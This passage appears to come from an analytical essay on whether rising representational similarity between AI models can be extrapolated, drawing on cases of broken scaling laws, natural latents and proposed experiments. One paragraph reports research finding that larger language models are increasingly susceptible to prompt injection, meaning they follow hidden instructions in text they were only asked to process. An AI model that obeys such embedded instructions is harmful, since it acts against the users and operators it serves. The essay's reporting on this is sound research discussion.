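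Good loss predictions could not reveal the mistake in the estimated best model size, because loss changes little near the best size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more computation to reach the same loss.

### Double descent

In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises over a middle range of sizes and then falls again. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first fall or from the rise would miss the reversal that followed. The usual explanation is that the error peaks near the size at which a network can barely fit its training data, including any mistakes in them. Larger networks can fit the same data in smoother ways that work better on new examples.

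The smallest models' errors give little sign of the peak. The ratio of model size to data is a better guide, but the training method matters too. Kaplan and colleagues knew of research predicting a transition where model size reaches dataset size, but they did not observe one. They suggested that it might require training far longer than usual, and they had ended each run once its error on new data stopped falling.

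### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is a decline in performance as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of a public contest to find tasks with this property. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested larger models and found that performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks, where extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

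One proposed cause of the U shape is that medium-sized models solve an easier task than the one they were given. Suppose a question contains the word "not". A small model guesses, a medium-sized model answers as if the "not" were missing, and a large model answers correctly. As model size increases, accuracy falls below chance before it rises.

The falling part of the curve showed no sign of the recovery, but results from a modified test did. When the researchers put one worked example in the prompt, every inverse-scaling task became U-shaped or flat. A trend that disappears after such a small change is a poor basis for long extrapolation.

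On one task, prompt injection, performance improved with model size at first and then got worse. The task tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in text it is only supposed to process. McKenzie and colleagues expect susceptibility to such attacks to keep showing inverse scaling, likely because small models fail to detect the hidden instruction, while larger ones interpret it well enough to follow it.

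### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this definition, extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict an emergent ability.

According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*⁵.

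| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole number |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

When a model is scored on whether it gets whole numbers right, steady improvement on single digits appears as a late, sudden gain. A forecaster who had tracked accuracy on single digits would have expected that gain.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues reply that a smooth metric can show progress where there is none. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, yet neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and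 colleagues found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that discontinuities remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic. The choice of metric probably explains many jumps, but not all.

A smooth average can also hide real jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn separate skills, the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the *k*th most common skill has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+α)), and every missing skill adds the same loss whenever the text calls for it. After a network has learned *n* skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

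$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law even though the network acquires each skill all at once. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence of such a pattern in language models.

### The broken power law

An ordinary power law can't turn around. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

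$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here *x* is the scale and *y* is the measured quantity. The constant *b* sets the height of the curve, and *y* approaches *a* as the power-law part shrinks to zero. Well before the break at *x* = *d*, *y* − *a* is proportional to *x*^(−*c*₀), and well after it, *y* − *a* is proportional to *x*^(−(*c*₀+*c*₁)). A smaller *f* makes the break sharper.

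The formula could describe similarity, as in this invented example. Here *a* is 0, *b* is 0.08 and *c*₀ is −0.15, with a sharp break (*f* = 0.1) at *x* = 10,000. The tested models range from *x* = 1 to *x* = 100, and only *c*₁ differs between the rows.

| After the break | *x* = 1 | *x* = 100 | *x* = 10,000 | *x* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rise (*c*₁ = 0) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
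| Plateau (*c*₁ = 0.15) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reversal (*c*₁ = 0.30) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Up to *x* = 100, the three curves differ by less than one part in 10²⁰, so no realistic measurement could distinguish them. The four curves compared earlier differed slightly within the data, so data from enough models could have distinguished them. Even a much more gradual break (*f* = 1) would lower the reversal curve by only 0.0005 at *x* = 100, far less than the scatter between real models.

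Caballero and colleagues concede that no current method can extrapolate a scaling curve past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. They trained small networks to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included networks trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit had to include points at 415 examples or more.

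Within that limit, the formula extrapolated more accurately than four simpler formulas in 50 of 72 image-classification cases and 15 of 20 language cases. It could also describe double descent in translation models. However, with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, and in most of the tests the data used for the fit already covered the region around a break. The results therefore show only that it can continue a curve after a break, not that it can predict one.

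### How often downstream scores follow their curves

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 downstream tasks, meaning tasks other than the one that training optimises. An earlier study had modelled performance on these tasks as a simple function of the loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to predict.

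The 61% figure includes noisy tasks, which may have a steady underlying trend, and tasks with no trend at all, so it is not the share of downstream trends that break. A trend's shape can also depend on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two studies and show three whose trends differed. On a test of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a reading test, a trend was visible only in the study whose models covered a wider range of losses.

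Measuring the loss on a different collection of text also reversed which of two groups of models, trained on different datasets, seemed to improve faster on a task.

More recent work suggests that better methods can remove some of this irregularity. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast downstream accuracy from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network outperformed logistic curves by 44%. Neither result gives a new proportion to compare with the 39%.

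Trying too few training settings can also hide a trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied language models with as few as 4 million parameters, a size at which other researchers had found scaling laws for loss unreliable. They saw no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 training settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to different conclusions, and that papers often leave out the details needed to check them.

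### Trends that sped up

Some recent breaks have been upward. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tracked the best performance that models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. This upper boundary stayed about the same over time for most abilities, but it kept rising for mathematical reasoning, where a forecast based on older models would have been too low.

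Training after the initial text-prediction stage is a likely reason, because it can greatly improve performance without adding to pretraining computation. This was hard to predict from older data, since the horizontal axis did not measure what developers had changed. METR's time horizons also rose above the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues had fitted to them. The logistic forecast was therefore wrong, but this does not show that METR's original exponential trend changed.

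### Which cases resemble similarity

The success of scaling laws for loss is weak evidence that similarity between models' representations will keep rising. Training lowers the loss directly. A larger network can in principle copy a smaller one by leaving its extra parts unused, so with good training and enough data its loss should be no higher than the smaller network's. Developers also abandon training runs whose loss is too high. Nothing comparable keeps similarity from falling, except where a model learns by copying another. If a new training method lowered the loss but made a model less similar to other developers' models, its developer would have no reason to reject the method.

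If similarity were tightly linked to loss, it could still share some of loss's regularity. Huh and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the two. But Lourie and colleagues, in their work on small models, cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capability provided they were pretrained on the same data. Published similarity trends compare models trained on different data, so the link between loss and similarity might not hold across them.

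Downstream scores are a closer match for similarity, since both are by-products of training, are compared across assorted models, and have trends that depend on the test. Swapping the text used to measure the loss could reverse a downstream comparison, much as changing the captions or the gallery changes a similarity curve. Similarity has the advantage of being less likely to jump than a score for whole answers, because it averages over many inputs. The exception may be the strictest test, with ten neighbours in a gallery of millions. Present models score close to zero on it, as weak models do on five-digit arithmetic, so a late rise there would not be surprising.

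Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that clean trends on combined test sets can hide differences between the groups within them. Representational similarity might rise on photographs of everyday objects and fall on medical scans while the average stayed level.

The error in the 2020 recipe came largely from the embedding's share of the parameters, which changed with model size. Raw CKA similarity has the same weakness, because its chance level rises with the width of the networks. In both cases, a smooth curve over the tested range can be partly an artifact of the measurement method.

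The nearest precedent for a reversal at high capability is prompt injection, where greater capability seems to have had both a helpful and a harmful effect on the same score, and the harmful one dominated only in larger models. Representational similarity would reverse in the same way if stronger models kept learning more shared structure but, past some point, gained specialised structure even faster. Double descent is a closer parallel to the block structure in wide image classifiers, since both depend on a network's capacity relative to its data.

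### Why the cases give no frequency

These cases are not a random sample. The organisers of the inverse-scaling contest asked for tasks on which larger models do worse, so finding eleven doesn't show how common such tasks are. Six of the eleven turned U-shaped, but that is a proportion of unusual tasks. Caballero and colleagues state that every plot in their paper includes the region around at least one break, so those plots can't show how often breaks occur. Lists of emergent abilities likewise leave out abilities that improved gradually.

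Suppose researchers follow 1,000 trends and 50 of them break. If they write about all 50 breaks but only 50 of the 950 trends that continued, half of the published cases will be breaks, even though only 5% of the trends broke. But a company whose loss forecast fails may keep the result to itself, which would make scaling laws for loss look more reliable than they are.

Even an unbiased list would leave open which trends to count, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Similarity is a by-product of training, which suggests comparing its rise with trends in downstream scores, 39% of which behaved predictably in the audit by Lourie and colleagues. Similarity is also an average over many inputs that has risen as loss has fallen, which suggests comparing it with loss laws, most of which have held in published tests. The odds that the trend will continue differ greatly between these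 two classes, and the similarity data do not show which class is right.

How often trends break also depends on the range of computation over which researchers follow them. A trend followed over a tenfold increase has had fewer chances to break than one followed over a millionfold increase. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list the trends before knowing how they turned out, follow all of them over the same range and count the breaks. The 2025 audit comes closest because it started from a fixed set of 46 tasks, but it covers one set of experiments and sorts tasks by the shape of their curves without testing a forecast for each.

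## Projecting to much stronger systems without a theory

The argument that much stronger systems will represent the world more alike has four premises:

1. Similarity rose with capability over the observed range.
2. The similarity score tracks the kind of agreement that the conclusion is about.
3. Whatever caused the rise will go on operating in stronger systems.
4. It will have the same effect there.

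If all four are true, much stronger systems will be more alike than present ones. Huh and colleagues conclude that the next generation of models will be more alike and, more far-reachingly, that all capable models approach a common endpoint. The data support the first conclusion much better than the second.

### How much the argument can carry

The rise in similarity scores is well established for older models but in doubt for newer ones. Whether a score measures the right kind of agreement depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. The rise is clearest in scores that compare neighbours or the order of distances, but people who rely on the projection usually care whether systems share concepts.

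*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same thing. It draws on the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, it is unclear whether it represents horses or a category that includes both. Similarly, two image models might both group photographs of wolves together, one because of the animal and the other because of the snow behind it. If every wolf in the test set stands in snow, the two models could get a perfect similarity score.

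The premise about the effect must be about the *net* effect, so it holds only if no opposing cause, such as specialised training, becomes stronger than the original one.

Some invented probabilities show where the weakness lies. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Next generation | Much stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity rose | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The score tracks the right agreement | 0.8 | 0.8 |
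| The cause continues | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The net effect is the same | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The last row gives the chance that the argument succeeds, though its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Better measurements of present models would mainly reduce uncertainty about the first two premises. Even if both premises were certain, the figure for much stronger systems would rise only to 0.40.

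### Direction and level

A forecast can concern the direction of similarity or its level. Suppose the score is 0.16 at the end of the data and is rising by 0.02 per unit of capability. Suppose also that the slope can change by at most 0.004 per unit. After *h* more units, the score *s*(*h*) must satisfy

$$|s(h)-(0.16+0.02h)|\leq 0.002h^2$$

| Units beyond the data | Straight line | Possible range |
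|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.178 to 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.91 |

One unit out, the score's direction and level are both nearly certain. At five units, the score must be higher than today's, but its level is uncertain. At ten units, it may not be higher than today's. The score could also start to fall after five units and stay above today's 0.16 for some time, so models could be more alike than they are today without still becoming more alike.

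This projection depends entirely on the limit of 0.004, and measurements within the observed range can't show that the limit holds beyond that range. The limit has to come from a theory or from an assumption that the curve stays about as smooth as it has been.

Many uses of the projection depend on how similar representations will become, not just on whether similarity will rise. A rise from 0.16 to 0.17 would confirm the predicted direction but give little support to the hope that strong AI systems will share most of their concepts. Koepke and colleagues tested the predicted levels only slightly beyond the range of the older data, and the old trend line failed on four of the six benchmarks.

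### Whether the cause will continue

Researchers don't agree on what caused the rise in convergence, and the proposed causes lead to different predictions for stronger models. Huh and colleagues favour three causes but also mention social ones. Developers often want systems that reason as people do, and they prefer designs that run well on available hardware. Both habits could make models more alike even if other forms of intelligence are possible.

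| Possible cause | What could end its effect |
|---|---|
| Training on more tasks | Few workable representations remain to rule out, or developers specialise |
| Larger networks | Networks are already large enough to reach the best representation |
| Preference for simple solutions | The simplest solution differs between training sets |
| Overlapping training data | Overlap is complete, or developers turn to private or generated data |
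| Similar designs and hardware | A new architecture replaces the common one |

A cause of convergence can persist without raising similarity further. Once networks are large enough to find the best representation, making them larger won't make them more similar. Overlap in training data has a maximum, and the overlap could shrink while capability grows. A forecaster who doesn't know which cause matters can't tell which of these events to watch for.

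### What a theory would add

A useful theory would supply a formula for the convergence curve, the limit it approaches, and the conditions under which the trend fails. Existing theories supply only some of these. Huh and colleagues derive a limit in which representations become identical if observations lose no information, but their derivation does not give the rate at which models approach that limit as they become more capable.

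*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* gives a limit and conditions for failure. It studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only forms weighted sums of its inputs, placed between fixed layers that can differ from network to network. The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the connections in small steps, each based on a few random examples. The proof approximates this as minimising

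$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, η is the step size, and the second term grows as the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the connections. Among the lowest-loss solutions, those that minimise the second term have the same representation in every layer of every network, up to rotation and scale.

In this model, the agreement comes from the training method, not from any of the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. The proof suggests at least six ways to break it, including letting the network's errors depend on the input, as they usually do in practice. Ramidi and Scharp cite a related prediction that small changes to training, such as a penalty on large connection strengths or more varied data, can weaken or destroy the agreement. The theorem has a definite limit but does not explain the published curves. It covers networks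 of any depth and any width above a minimum, so it gives no reason for similarity to rise gradually as fully trained networks get larger.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell offer a candidate theory of when two minds must share a concept. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Alice's latent Λ is natural over two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

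The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, either part tells Alice nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy. Alice can work out Λ from either part alone:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. The temperature can be estimated from either of two well-separated regions, and once it is known, the motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

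The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is then a function of Bob's, because Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and they share Alice's latent because either one determines it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of calculating her latent from his only if she can calculate it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

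The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is more common, and repeats this with a second batch. The two majorities nearly always match, so after seeing the second batch, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain on average. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

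This explains how agents with different internal models could still share a concept, but several gaps remain between the theorem and a forecast of how similar neural networks' representations will be.

Natural latents do not always exist. If each batch contained a single toss, the bias would still satisfy mediation, but nobody could recover it from one toss. No other variable would exactly meet both conditions. It is an empirical question how much of the world resembles the gas and how much the single tosses.

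The assumption of equal predictions is also least secure for a much stronger system, because such a system should predict many things better than a weaker one. The two systems need to agree only about the parts of the world in question, so the theorem could still cover everyday objects, but not whatever only the stronger system can predict. Nielsen and colleagues showed that nearly equal predictions are not enough by themselves. The two conditions must also hold, and nobody has shown that the activations of large trained networks meet them.

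Even if they did, similarity scores could stay low. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 independent neurons with equal variance. One neuron in each records the temperature exactly, and the other 999 have nothing in common across the networks. Both networks contain the shared latent, yet the correlation between their kernels would be about 0.001. The theorem concerns what one agent could calculate from another's latent, while a similarity score depends on how much of their whole representations the networks have in common.

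The theorem doesn't include capability, so it gives no rate at which learners find natural latents and no threshold above which they have most of them. Wentworth and Lorell don't prove that training leads learners to use natural latents, but they give an intuitive reason to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the link between the observed parts, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that any one part can reveal, which suits a system that must handle missing inputs.

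A fuller theory could turn the idea into a curve. In the comments under the essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis describes a discrete set of natural abstractions, of which weak agents use some and highly capable, general agents use nearly all. Suppose each of two systems has independently learned a fraction *p* of that set and also has private abstractions numbering *q* times the size of the set. The share of all the abstractions in use that both systems have is

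$$\text{overlap}=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2+2q}$$

| Stage | *p* | *q* | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

With these invented values, overlap rises until the systems run out of shared abstractions to learn, then falls as private ones accumulate. If no private abstractions appeared, overlap would rise to 1. If the systems also learned the natural abstractions in the same order and at the same pace, it would be 1 from the start. Choosing among these curves requires a theory that predicts the order in which learners acquire abstractions and how quickly private ones accumulate, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem predicts neither.

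### Extrapolating without a theory

One objection is that good forecasts often need no theory. People predicted sunrise long before they understood the solar system, and developers successfully extrapolated the loss of language models without agreeing on why it falls as it does. A forecaster who waited for a theory would fail to predict many trends that continued.

This is a good defence of short extrapolations. The comparison with sunrise is less helpful for long ones, because tomorrow's sunrise happens under almost the same conditions as today's, while a much stronger model is by definition outside the conditions in which researchers collected the data.

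It is also unclear which pattern to extend to stronger models. Ramidi and Scharp recount a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which they use to question whether shared concepts must be fundamental. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds that people first see after 2050. Likewise, every similarity score so far could fit both "rises with capability" and "rises up to some untested capability and then falls". The first description is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it by default. But it doesn't specify how far similarity rises, and which curve looks simplest depends on the units used to measure capability.

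Another objection is that the theories are no more trustworthy than the trend, because they assume lossless observations, linear networks or ideal reasoners. Shi and colleagues found some evidence for this. They proved two theorems about which kinds of agreement training produces, one for a linear network that learns to reconstruct its input and one for a simple model of contrastive learning. In preregistered tests, the main predictions held in those models, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

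An idealised theory is therefore a poor source for a number such as the similarity of models in 2030, but it can still show what to measure. In the contrastive model of Shi and colleagues, two learners with different training objectives converge on the same order of distances but not the same distances, because each represents the same relation on its own scale. If real networks behaved this way, rank-based RSA could approach 1 while CKA levelled off lower, and a trend line fitted to one score would not show that the other had a different limit.

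### Human-scale data and instruments

The shared structure might also reflect how people record the world. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary photographs capture only the light people can see, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, and are usually taken from human eye level. Audio formats match human hearing. Language models learn from what people chose to write about, and all the data come from one planet. Koepke and colleagues make a related point using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular organism perceives it. A tick's Umwelt consists of temperature differences and a bat's of echoes.

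This objection casts doubt on the assumption that the cause of rising similarity will continue. A much stronger system might learn mainly from its own experiments, from simulations or from instruments that no person can read unaided, and the conditions that made earlier models alike would then no longer apply to it. The objection is consistent with the past rise in similarity, and with a further rise among systems that learn from the same human records. Ramidi and Scharp separate the claim that shared structure is growing from the claims that it is accurate and that it is fundamental, and the projection depends only on the first.

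*Abstractions are not Natural* takes this further and argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. In one thought experiment, two programs control the same grid of 36 black or white squares. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making a white rim around a black centre. The essay predicts that the first program will form the concept of a top half and the second will form the concept of a rim.

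The defender in the comments replies that such narrow goals prove little, because the hypothesis concerns systems with general abilities. The defender argues that systems with different sensors can still converge, but the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be first. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be false if general, capable systems failed to converge under different pressures. For systems with unlike sensors, the defender therefore expects convergence to start low and rise with capability, while the other side expects it to stay low.

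Models of molecules and materials provide some evidence that convergence extends beyond photographs and captions of familiar objects. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that take in chemical formulas written as text, three-dimensional positions of atoms, or proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more similar its representations were to those of the best model. A local and a global measure of similarity gave much the same result.

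But scientists chose which substances to simulate and how to describe them, so people shaped these data too. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data influenced the representations more than architecture did. One model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the atomic models trained on materials, including one with a very similar architecture. That fits the view that shared data cause much of the similarity.

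### Tests that are possible now

Researchers can test the proposed causes with families of models that differ in one factor. They could test the effect of shared data by training equally able models on sources that overlap by 0%, 50% and 100%. They could test the claim about sensors by giving systems in the same environment colour cameras, black-and-white cameras or sonar, and training each kind at several sizes. If the gap between systems with different sensors closed as ability grew, that would support the defender's reply. Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds in which researchers know every underlying factor and generate images, sounds and text from them. Researchers could then check whether models recover those factors or merely develop similar representations.

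Researchers can use inputs far from the training data to test whether agreement holds in new conditions. Edamadaka and colleagues gave unfamiliar molecules to models trained mainly on materials. Nearly all the models produced representations that held little information and resembled one another. The models agreed less on nearest neighbours than they did for familiar materials, but more on overall arrangement. High similarity on unfamiliar inputs can thus be a shared failure, so researchers need to check how much useful information the representations contain as well as how alike they are.

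The choice of inputs matters even within one collection, because an average can hide images on which models disagree. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how much vision models agree on a single image. It could help researchers find test images that produce disagreement, such as a wolf without snow. These tests put current models in new conditions, but a stronger model might handle the same images quite differently.

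Forecasts registered before new models appear would test the projection. Each forecast should give a range for the score and the probability that it will rise, so that others can judge level and direction separately. It should also fix the inputs, the capability measure and the layers to compare, because a forecaster who chose the layers afterwards might be able to choose the direction of the trend. Shi and colleagues found that, for the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the best CKA score over all layers turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend with language-model size kept its sign.

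A short-range forecast can be informative even though the scores of single models scatter. Suppose one forecaster expects a continued rise and predicts an average score of 0.18 for the next generation, another predicts 0.16, and both expect single models to scatter by 0.012. A score of 0.175 from one model is about twice as probable under the first forecast. Ten independent models averaging 0.175 would favour the first forecast by about 1,000 to 1. An average of 0.16 would strongly favour the second, though a reversal might still follow.
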